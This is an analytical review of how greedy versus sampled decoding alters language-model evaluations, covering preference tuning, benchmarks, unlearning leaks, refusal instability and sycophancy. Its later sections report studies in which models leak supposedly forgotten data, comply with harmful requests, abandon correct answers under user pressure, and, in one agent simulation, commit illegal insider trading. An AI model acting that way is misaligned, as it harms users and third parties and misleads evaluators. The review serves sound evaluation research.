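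DPO was less robust than PPO when Rafailov and colleagues tested the models on news articles, which neither had seen in training. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.25 lowered DPO's win rate from 36% to 31% and PPO's from 26% to 23%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern for PPO. They compared their own method with DPO and PPO on the same Reddit dataset, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and temperatures of 0.25, 0.75 and 1. DPO again did better as the temperature fell, but PPO did worse. They suggest that PPO did best at $T = 1$ because it was trained at that temperature.

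That explanation is incomplete. The RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the model, so the 2023 PPO model was presumably also trained at $T = 1$, yet it did best at temperature 0.

The two experiments also differ in that Rafailov and colleagues compared each model with human-written summaries, whereas Xu and colleagues compared the models with each other. In a direct comparison, PPO's win rate can fall just because DPO improves. But the results still conflict, because as the temperature fell, PPO gained ground on DPO in the 2023 results and lost ground in the 2025 results.

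The models may have learned different things. Xu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a different reward model. Lowering the temperature generally makes a model produce its most likely summaries more often, so whether it helps depends on how good those summaries are. One of the PPO summaries that Xu and colleagues print is three sentences copied almost word for word from the post. Their instructions to the judge favour the shorter summary if it is clear and keeps the main idea. If copying was PPO's most likely response, lowering the temperature would have produced more of it, and the judge would have marked it down. One example cannot establish this, but counting copied sentences at each temperature would test it.

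On a dialogue dataset, Xu and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order at all three temperatures, with PPO last, so PPO's decline at low temperatures is not a general rule either. They did not test greedy decoding on either dataset.

### Seven benchmarks

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, made a much broader comparison. They tested chat and instruction-tuned models under greedy decoding and under sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation, drawing many samples for each item:

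| Benchmark | Task | Items | Samples per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 164 | 128 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 1,319 | 128 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions | 3,000 | 32 |
| MixEval | Questions with short answers | 4,000 | 16 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General instructions | 805 | 16 |
| Arena-Hard | Mostly technical requests | 500 | 16 |
| WildBench v2 | Difficult requests from real users | 1,024 | 16 |

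The results for six of the benchmarks follow, with the greedy score first and the average sampled score second. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against another model's answers.

| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MixEval | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 / 84.1 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 80.1 / 75.2 | 49.6 / 50.1 | 89.2 / 88.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 |
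| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 47.8 / 50.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 48.2 / 35.7 | 74.5 / 73.1 | 13.7 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 18.0 | 70.0 / 68.6 | 52.1 / 49.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 55.5 / 36.4 | 82.9 / 81.0 | 32.8 / 27.0 | 23.1 / 24.1 | 74.0 / 72.7 | 65.5 / 64.3 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 64.6 / 49.3 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 42.8 / 40.9 | 34.9 / 35.0 | 81.9 / 81.8 | 83.2 / 82.2 |
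| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7 / 48.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 23.7 / 16.1 | 18.2 / 19.1 | 76.2 / 76.2 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 12.5 / 12.6 | 15.4 / 13.0 | 69.8 / 70.0 | 49.7 / 48.4 |

The decoding rule affects scores most on programming tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 58.5% of HumanEval under greedy decoding but only 31.8% under sampling. One wrong token can break a program, so even a small chance of error at each token adds up. If each token of a 150-token program had a 0.4% chance of breaking it, sampling would break 45% of otherwise correct programs, which is about the relative drop in Llama's score.

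Sampling also finds solutions that greedy decoding misses. With 128 attempts per problem, the same Llama model solved 92.1% of HumanEval at least once.

The loss is far larger than the drop of about 1 point that Shi and colleagues found when they switched Llama 2's chat model from greedy decoding to top-k sampling. Truncation is a likely reason, because top-k sampling with $k = 5$ excludes the long tail of improbable tokens, which Song and colleagues left in. But the two studies also used different models and problems. Song and colleagues caution that the framework they used for HumanEval and GSM8K may differ from the usual way of prompting chat models, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other set-ups.

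A GSM8K problem printed in the paper shows how greedy decoding can overstate a model's ability. A boy's parents pay \$60 for ten karate classes and will not sign him up again if the classes end up costing more than \$10 each. The problem asks how many he can miss. He has to attend at least six, so the answer is four. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B-Instruct divides \$60 by ten classes to get a price of \$6 per class, then wrongly subtracts that price from the number of classes and arrives at the correct answer of four. Under sampling, the model gets the wrong answer 89% of the time, but the greedy score counts the problem as solved.

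### When the ranking of models changes

Song and colleagues point to Arena-Hard, where Qwen2-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but trails it by 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling. The greedy lead of 0.2 points equals one question in 500, so the models are effectively tied under greedy decoding, while Llama leads clearly under sampling.

Their GSM8K results include a much larger reversal in ranking. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller model that they tested separately, solves 63.1% of the problems under greedy decoding, 17 points more than Mistral-7B. Under sampling it solves 36.5%, 5.5 points fewer than Mistral-7B.

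To measure how well the two rankings agree, Song and colleagues use Kendall's τ. Without ties, it is the share of model pairs in the same order under both rules minus the share in the opposite order. The lowest value was 0.714, for GSM8K. Among the seven models in the table, 18 of the 21 pairs keep their order and three reverse, so $\tau = (18 - 3)/21 = 0.714$. Qwen2-7B, the model that loses most from sampling on this benchmark, is in two of the three reversed pairs. The other values were:

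| Benchmark | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.916 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.872 |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.872 |
| MixEval | 0.789 |
| HumanEval | 0.778 |

These figures are a poor guide to how much the scores change. MixEval has a lower τ than Arena-Hard, although no model's MixEval score changed by more than 2.1 points in the main results. Several models score almost the same on MixEval, so tiny changes are enough to swap their ranks.

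### When the decoding rule hardly matters

On MixEval and MMLU-Redux, greedy decoding and sampling give similar scores for most models. Song and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of possible answers. On MMLU-Redux, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the samples could differ widely in wording and still end in the same letter.

Differences of 2 or 3 points on these benchmarks should be interpreted cautiously. Song and colleagues report Qwen2-7B's greedy score on MMLU as 64.4% in one place and 61.0% in another. The sampled score is 61.7%, so greedy decoding is 2.7 points better by the first figure and 0.7 points worse by the second.

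AlpacaEval is the only benchmark on which sampling beat greedy decoding for most models, six of the seven. For four of those six, the advantage was smaller than the standard deviation between sampling runs, so the evidence that sampling improves the answers is weak. Llama-3-8B showed the clearest gain with sampling, 2.4 points, but Mistral-7B's score fell by the same amount.

Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval differs because its tasks are easier and half of them ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard is about coding and debugging. Their WildBench results, which are broken down by task type, fit this explanation. When sampling replaced greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B's score barely changed on creative tasks (42.2 to 42.4) but fell from 24.1 to 16.0 on coding and debugging. Yi-1.5-6B's score stayed at 32.1 on creative tasks and fell from 16.7 to 12.8 on coding. Qwen2-7B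 was an exception, losing 8 points even on creative tasks.

Varying the temperature of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a similar effect. At $T = 1.5$ the model scored poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval but still fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. An odd word choice can do less harm to a poem or a piece of advice than to a calculation.

### Variation between runs after preference tuning

The main results do not compare any model before and after preference tuning, so Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and six versions of it that other researchers had tuned further on preference data, using DPO, SimPO, IPO and three related methods. With further tuning, the standard deviation between sampling runs fell on AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, but average quality did not always improve. SimPO and KTO, one of the related methods, lowered the MMLU score.

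Song and colleagues suggest that tuning may have made the sampled outputs less diverse, as sharpening would. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the samples are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score over $n$ problems is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Each problem contributes most to the variation between runs when its $p_i$ is one half, and nothing when it is 0 or 1. The standard deviation therefore falls whether the model becomes reliably right or reliably wrong, and we can't tell which has happened from the fall alone.

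Something other than random sampling also seems to have varied between the runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 64.4% on GSM8K's 1,319 problems. If the samples were independent, the standard deviation of its score between runs would be at most 1.3 points, but Song and colleagues report 2.5. Part of the decrease after tuning could therefore have a cause unrelated to the model's probabilities.

### Repetition loops

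A greedy score can also be low because the model never finishes its answer. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, the large differences between greedy and sampled scores appeared only in models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which often got stuck in repetition. That paper also gives scores from before training, so the gains can be compared. The table uses the average over six mathematics benchmarks and the versions trained on all 1,389 problems of one dataset:

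| Model | Decoding rule | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Sampled | 19.9% | 40.1% | +20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Greedy | 22.8% | 41.8% | +19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Sampled | 53.6% | 56.6% | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Greedy | 38.7% | 46.1% | +7.4 |

Qwen's gain is nearly the same under greedy and sampled decoding, but DeepSeek's is more than twice as large under greedy decoding. The difference may arise because training taught DeepSeek to avoid some of the loops, so it isn't necessarily evidence that the model learned more mathematics than the sampled scores indicate.

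The paper compares ten versions of DeepSeek, most of them trained on small selections of problems. Their average scores lie within 1.5 points of each other under sampling but range from 39.3% to 46.1% under greedy decoding. The version trained on all the data has the lowest average under sampling and the highest under greedy decoding. Most of the ranking under greedy decoding is probably noise. The standard deviation between training runs with different random seeds was as high as 9.6 points under greedy decoding and never above 1.7 under sampling.

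Among greedy responses from the untrained models, 21.3% of Qwen's and 22.5% of DeepSeek's ended in a word-for-word loop. Inside a loop, the question has almost no influence on the next token. When the researchers computed each token's log-probability with and without the question in the prompt, the average difference for Qwen was 0.0998 before the loop began and 0.0012 after.

Sampling can escape a loop if an alternative token has enough probability. Suppose each repeated token has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01. Greedy decoding stays in the loop forever. Sampling at $T = 1$ almost certainly leaves it within 1,000 tokens, but at $T = 0.6$ it has a 62% chance of staying for all 1,000. Adding a top-p cutoff of 0.95 removes the alternative, so the model never leaves the loop.

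The paper's sampled scores use those settings, $T = 0.6$ and a cutoff of 0.95. If these settings prevent loops, they must do so early, while the alternative still has the roughly 14.6% probability it needs to stay within the cutoff.

The loops may not explain the whole difference. They were about as common in Qwen as in DeepSeek, yet Qwen's greedy scores were no worse than its sampled ones. Perhaps Qwen looped mainly on problems it would have failed anyway, or stopped looping after training. DeepSeek could also write up to 32,768 tokens under sampling but only 12,288 under greedy decoding, whereas Qwen's limit was 2,688 under both. The higher limit could have let DeepSeek finish long arguments that the lower one would have cut off, though it would not have helped a response stuck in a loop.

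### Token caps and thinking mode

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the evaluator's length limit cuts the response off before the answer, the response scores zero, even if the reasoning was correct.

A cap on response length can reverse the apparent effect of tuning if tuning makes responses longer. Suppose a reference model finishes 95% of its responses within the cap and gets 60% of those right, while a tuned model finishes only 50% but gets 80% of those right. If unfinished responses score zero, the reference model scores 57% and the tuned model 40%.

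Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes an evaluation that made a trained model look broken. It left thinking mode on, so the model reasoned at length before answering, but allowed only 512 tokens. With thinking off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and stricter rules for finding the answer, the model scored 90.5% and its untrained version 89.5%. Verma treats that one-point difference as noise. Because three settings changed at once, the example does not show how much the 512-token limit alone lowered the score.

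Thinking mode itself can reverse a result. Verma trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on checkable answers and tested it on the problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Evaluation | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10.0% | 26.7% | +16.7 |
| Thinking mode on, average over several seeds | 45.8% | 22.2% | −23.6 |

The competition has 30 problems, so the greedy gain is five more solved problems in a single run. Verma attributes most of the gain to how the evaluation extracted answers rather than to better reasoning.

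Thinking mode raised the untrained model's score by almost 36 points and lowered the trained model's by 4.5. The training seems to have damaged the model's ability to benefit from extended reasoning. However, a 32-billion-parameter model that Verma also trained gained about 5 points with thinking on.

This reversal is not evidence about greedy versus sampled decoding. Thinking mode changes what the model writes before its answer, and the average over seeds suggests the second evaluation also used sampling. To separate the two effects, Verma would have needed greedy and sampled scores with thinking both on and off.

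### Contrastive decoding

An unnoticed shift towards greedy decoding can also make a method look effective. Contrastive decoding aims to stop models that take images as input from describing objects that are not there. At each step, the model runs once normally and once impaired, for example by noise added to the image. The method then adds the difference between each token's logits in the two runs to its normal logit. This should penalise tokens that the model favours regardless of the image.

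The method usually comes with a plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose probability is less than a fraction $\beta$ of the top token's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and only two possible tokens, it removes a token if its probability is below about 9%. At $\beta = 1$ only the top token remains, so sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested the constraint without the contrast. They had three models caption 500 photographs and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object:

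| Decoding rule | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrastive, noise added to the image, β = 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrastive, most informative parts of the image removed, β = 0.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint only, β = 0.1 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. For Qwen and InternVL, the constraint alone gave more than 90% of greedy decoding's improvement, and adding the contrast made the results worse. But for LLaVA, one of the contrastive methods did slightly better than the constraint alone.

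Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size. On LLaVA, this lowered the percentage from 57.2 to 51.4 for the method that adds noise to the image, and from 51.8 to 51.5 for the other method. The contrast therefore seems to contribute nothing specific to absent objects. Their measure covers only 80 types of object, but this limitation applies to every row.

On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, contrastive decoding mostly moved the threshold between the two answers. Bendre and colleagues added one constant, which contained no information about any picture, to the log-odds of "Yes" for every question. This gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tried. They chose the best constant on the same questions, so the 86.9% is slightly inflated.

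Comparisons of tuned models can be misleading if the evaluator uses a different decoding rule for each model. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study, a PPO model decoded at temperature 0 beat the same model at temperature 1 in 83% of comparisons. An evaluator who thought these were two different models would have attributed the difference to training.

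## Unwanted behaviours under greedy and sampled decoding

Unwanted behaviours can matter even when they are rare in samples. A model that reveals private data in 5% of its samples is a hazard, even though that rate would be too low for a wanted behaviour, such as solving a problem, to be of much use. Greedy decoding may show neither behaviour. Researchers have compared the two decoding rules most closely for unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular information.

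### Leaks after unlearning

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted a response as a leak if it contained the keyword of the correct answer. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten everything. They then sampled many responses per question (1,024 in their standard set-up) and computed a 99% confidence upper bound on the probability of a leak. For 38% of the questions, this bound was above 10%.

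The bound is always higher than the observed leak rate, so a bound of 10% does not mean that the model leaked in 10% of its responses to a question. With 1,024 samples, though, the two are close. A question with no leaks has a bound of 0.45%, and a bound of 10% corresponds to about 80 leaks, or an observed rate of about 8%. The model therefore probably leaked often on more than a third of the questions.

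The true rates may be higher still, because Scholten and colleagues sampled with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, which can hide rare leaks entirely.

Their second benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model the authors' biographies and then try to make it forget some of them. On a single TOFU question, Scholten and colleagues compared pairs of unlearned models whose greedy answers leaked equally, and found that the models' sampled answers leaked very different amounts.

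Over the whole dataset, however, sampling hardly changed the average ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, scored 0.32 under greedy decoding and averaged 0.31 under sampling. Gradient difference, which also trains on text the model should keep, scored 0.33 and 0.32. Scholten and colleagues accept that greedy decoding estimated the average leakage of these two methods correctly. But they object that the average hides the spread between samples, and that leaking a password once can be as bad as leaking it often.

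Word overlap is a doubtful measure of leakage in this dataset. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. A response that says she writes fantasy gets a ROUGE score of 0.8, because nearly all the remaining words match.

Scholten and colleagues also sampled three models' responses to 100 harmful requests, and concluded that greedy evaluation can falsely indicate successful alignment. In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang likewise found that a single deterministic answer can make unlearning look better than it is. They both varied the wording of the questions and sampled several answers, so their result does not come from the decoding rule alone.

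### One leak in many tries

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE-News (questions about news articles) and the biology questions in WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. They drew 200 responses per question at temperatures and top-p cutoffs between 0.2 and 1, and also tested greedy decoding.

One of their methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is close to preference tuning. It treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected response. Its loss is $-\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta s(y))$, where $s(y)$ is again the log-ratio to the reference model. Apart from a constant factor, this is the DPO loss without the preferred response. The downward push on the response's probability weakens as the response becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.5$, the push is less than a fifth of its initial strength once the probability has dropped to a hundredth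 of its initial value, so training may well leave traces of the text.

Their main measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the worst of $k$ responses. If responses are scored only as leaking or not leaking, this is the chance that at least one of the $k$ leaks. On TOFU they used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 400 questions about 20 authors, and a classifier to detect whether a response implies the correct answer. The table gives the results for greedy decoding and for sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation. "Retrained" is a control model that was never trained on data about the 20 authors.

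| Model | Greedy | Sampled, average per response | At least one leak in 8 | At least one leak in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 30.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 25.2% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.5% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO (gives forgetting and retention different priorities) | 9.5% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
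| Retrained | 8.3% | 16.8% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues emphasise the steep rise from left to right and conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But much of the rise comes from counting leaks over more tries. A question that leaks in 1% of responses has a 72% chance of leaking at least once in 128 tries. The rise from 20.5% to 74.5% for NPO is therefore not evidence that sampling makes a leak more likely on each try. The first two columns allow that comparison, and greedy and sampled decoding differ there by only 1.5 points.

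The control model shows the same problem. It produced a correct answer at least once for 62.2% of the questions, although it had never read about the authors in them. Presumably it guessed, which isn't hard when the answer is a genre or a profession. NPO's 74.5% is therefore only about 12 points higher than the rate for a model that never learned the answers.

The relevant figure depends on the threat. Someone who can ask the same question 128 times and recognise the right answer needs only one response to leak it. For an ordinary user who asks once, the relevant figure is the average leak rate per response.

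The small difference between NPO's greedy and sampled averages conceals large changes on individual questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues divided the questions by greedy result, for a model whose rates match NPO's. On the 81% that did not leak under greedy decoding, sampling raised the rate from 0 to 10.7%. On the 19% that did leak, it lowered the rate from 100% to 62.4%. The two changes nearly cancel:

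$$0.81 \times 0.107 + 0.19 \times 0.624 \approx 0.205$$

The first group would matter to a company that must guarantee the removal of one person's data, because on some questions greedy decoding made the data look removed when it was not.

Unlearning looks somewhat more effective under greedy decoding. NPO lowered the leak rate by 15.3 points under greedy decoding and 10.3 under sampling, and BLUR-NPO lowered it by 24.8 and 19.7 points respectively. Gradient difference lowered it by nearly 5 points under both.

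Sampling makes the unlearned models look better when they are compared with the control, which never learned the material. NPO leaks 10.7 points more than the control under greedy decoding but only 3.7 points more under sampling, because the control's rate doubles. That rate rises because the control's most probable guess was wrong more often than its average guess.

Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that the methods mostly kept their order across decoding rules and values of $k$. In the table, only BLUR-NPO and the control change places. Another method, LoUK, leaked in 4.9% of sampled responses, less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but over 128 tries it leaked on 60.2% of the questions, compared with 55.2% for BLUR-NPO. LoUK's leaks must be spread more thinly across questions than BLUR-NPO's. An evaluator choosing between the two would have to decide how many attempts to guard against.

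The top-p cutoff affected leakage more than temperature did. With a cutoff of 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as $k$ grew, even at $T = 1$. With no cutoff, leakage grew with $k$ even at $T = 0.2$.

Early commitment helps explain why an improbable leak can still reveal the whole secret. In two leaking responses about the price of a driving test, the first digit had an average probability of 0.18, and the last digit 0.86. Once the model had drawn an unlikely first token, the rest of the secret was likely to follow.

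On the other two benchmarks, leakage also grew with the number of samples, except that NPO stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice biology questions at every setting. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. A leak rate near chance can mean that unlearning has damaged the model, as it appears to have done here. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked for free-form answers it wrote gibberish.

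### Removing leaks from the samples

Scholten and colleagues proposed an entropy penalty that concentrates the model's output probabilities when it answers questions about the forgotten material, so that sampled answers stay close to the greedy one. In their TOFU experiment, adding the penalty to NPO reduced the standard deviation between samples from 0.06 to 0.00 and left the average at about 0.20. They also switched to temperature 0 whenever the model's average confidence in a response exceeded 0.9.

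This deliberately sharpens the model's output distribution, which helps only if the top answer is safe. A model that becomes more certain of a leaking answer will leak more reliably. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the penalty without the temperature switch, and the resulting model leaked slightly more than one trained with plain NPO, whether under greedy decoding, in single samples or over 128 tries. Their model, learning rate and measure all differed from those of Scholten and colleagues, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

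Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples responses from the model during training, picks out those that leak, and adds them to the material to be forgotten. Over 128 tries, the resulting model leaked on 4.1% of the TOFU questions, far below the retrained control's 62.2%. RULE therefore does more than remove the knowledge, since the model avoids answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes produce by chance. This is probably fine if the purpose is secrecy, though a pattern of avoidance might itself reveal something.

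### Refusals that change between runs

A model may refuse a harmful request in one run and help in the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as judge, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label:

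| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Like leak@k, the flip rate depends on the number of responses sampled per request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and otherwise complies, five responses will include a flip 23% of the time and twenty responses 64% of the time.

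A higher flip rate does not mean more harmful help, since full compliance was lowest at $T = 1$, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at that temperature, in which case the drop would not indicate better safeguards. Many flips involve borderline labels. Over all 20 runs per model, 24.9% of requests flipped at least once, but only 11.4% did if partial help counts as refusal. When Larsen sorted the requests by topic for Llama, instability was greatest for requests for copyrighted text, where it is least clear what the model should do.

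The flip rate at temperature 0 was 7.8%, although one would expect zero because greedy decoding involves no random draw. One reason is that the models did not always write the same text when given the same request. Llama 3.1 gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

Rounding differences can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens even under greedy decoding. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that these differences arise because servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the sum. Engineers can enforce a fixed order, but this makes processing somewhat slower.

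The judge also contributed to the variation in labels. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given five identical greedy responses, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were sampled even when the tested model used greedy decoding.

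Those nine are a small part of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0, but they are only a lower bound on the flips caused by the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips. This extrapolation is rough, since identical responses may be easier or harder to judge than others, but the 7.8% clearly isn't a property of the models alone.

A single greedy run of Llama matched the majority label of five greedy runs for 98.7% of the requests, according to a second judge's labels. The greedy label is therefore stable, but it may still not represent what users see at $T = 1$.

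*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often safety failures occurred, not how often labels changed. It sampled the small model Gemma 3N E4B 100 times per prompt at each temperature. The failure rate was about 5.5% at $T = 0$, 6.8% at $T = 0.7$ and 7.6% at $T = 1$. Here greedy decoding understated the sampled rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

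Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rises with the number of samples before levelling off, and concludes that small samples systematically underestimate risk. If the responses are independent, the expected share of failures is the same in 3 responses as in 100, but the share of prompts with at least one failure rises with the number of responses. A small sample is likely to miss a rare failure on a given prompt, but it doesn't bias the average failure rate.

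### Rule-breaking by agents

Temperature has much larger effects in some simulations where the model acts as an agent, taking actions as well as writing text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that, in a scenario with an opportunity for illegal insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at $T = 0$ and 53.3% at $T = 0.6$. Qwen3's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%, while other models' rates hardly changed.

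A single choice between two tokens can hardly explain the DeepSeek result. If greedy decoding avoids a behaviour in such a choice, sampling produces it at most half the time at any temperature. Greedy decoding avoided the violation in 94.7% of runs, so the sampled rate could reach at most about 53%, and only if the two tokens were nearly tied in every one of those runs. More likely, the violation can begin at several points in the model's text.

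An evaluator who tested DeepSeek only at temperature 0 would have called it fairly safe in this scenario. Paraphrasing the scenario had a larger effect than changing the temperature, shifting the rate by up to 88.7 points. Libert and colleagues ran their main experiments, on three other dilemmas, only at $T = 0.7$, so those experiments do not show whether changing the temperature often causes such jumps.

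### Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

The studies of refusals and agents tested only finished models, so they cannot show how the decoding rule changes the apparent effect of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets of instructions and answers, with five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 440 unsafe requests and measured how often it fulfilled them.

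Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, at both $T = 0$ and $T = 0.7$. The Llama models' average rate of harmful responses was always higher at $T = 0.7$ than at $T = 0$, while temperature made no discernible difference for the Mistral models. Fraser and colleagues removed tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which keeps sampling closer to greedy decoding. Plain sampling might therefore have shown a larger effect of temperature.

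Differences between training seeds were large enough to hide the effect of temperature. At $T = 0.7$, after four epochs on one of the datasets, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. With 440 independent responses, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points. Fraser and colleagues warn that an evaluator who trained only one model per condition could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature. The training was ordinary imitation of example answers, not preference tuning.

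### Sycophancy

Researchers rarely report greedy and sampled rates together for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) both used greedy decoding for every model. The second paper studies how preference tuning can pass sycophancy from one model to another. It tests the models on 1,000 knowledge questions that they all first answer correctly. The user then challenges the answer, and the sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to a wrong one.

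Under greedy decoding, only questions where the challenge changes the model's top answer count towards that rate. A model that gave its first answer a probability of 51% passes the initial filter, as does one that gave it 99%, but a much smaller shift in probability will change the first model's answer.

The few comparisons across temperatures found little effect. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tested ways of making five models resist unfounded pressure while still accepting good evidence. It compared these methods under greedy decoding, then repeated the comparison under sampling with three seeds and each model's recommended decoding settings. Every average score under sampling was within four points of its greedy value, and the same method, the paper's own, came first for all five models.

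This is reassuring about that ranking, but the test conditions made the greedy and sampled scores more likely to agree. The test scored only the letter of the chosen answer, and all five models used top-p and top-k cutoffs. If a model is nearly certain of its letter, the two scores have to be close.

*SPINE* (2026) had a simulated user pressure DeepSeek V4 Pro over many turns, at four temperatures. By turn 25, the model had given up its position in 91% to 93% of conversations, with no consistent order by temperature. Rates that close to 100% leave little room for a difference, but the rates at turn 5 were also similar across temperatures. Because this measure is again cumulative, it shows that temperature did not determine whether the model eventually gave in, but temperature could still have affected individual replies.

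*Beacon* (2025) asked models to choose between two answers and found that results for three models were mostly stable between $T = 0.5$ and $T = 1$. At higher temperatures, some models stopped following the required format. The comparison did not include greedy decoding, so it cannot show whether sycophancy that is absent from the greedy answer appears in samples.

### Misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning

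Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Studies of it also seldom report greedy and sampled rates side by side.

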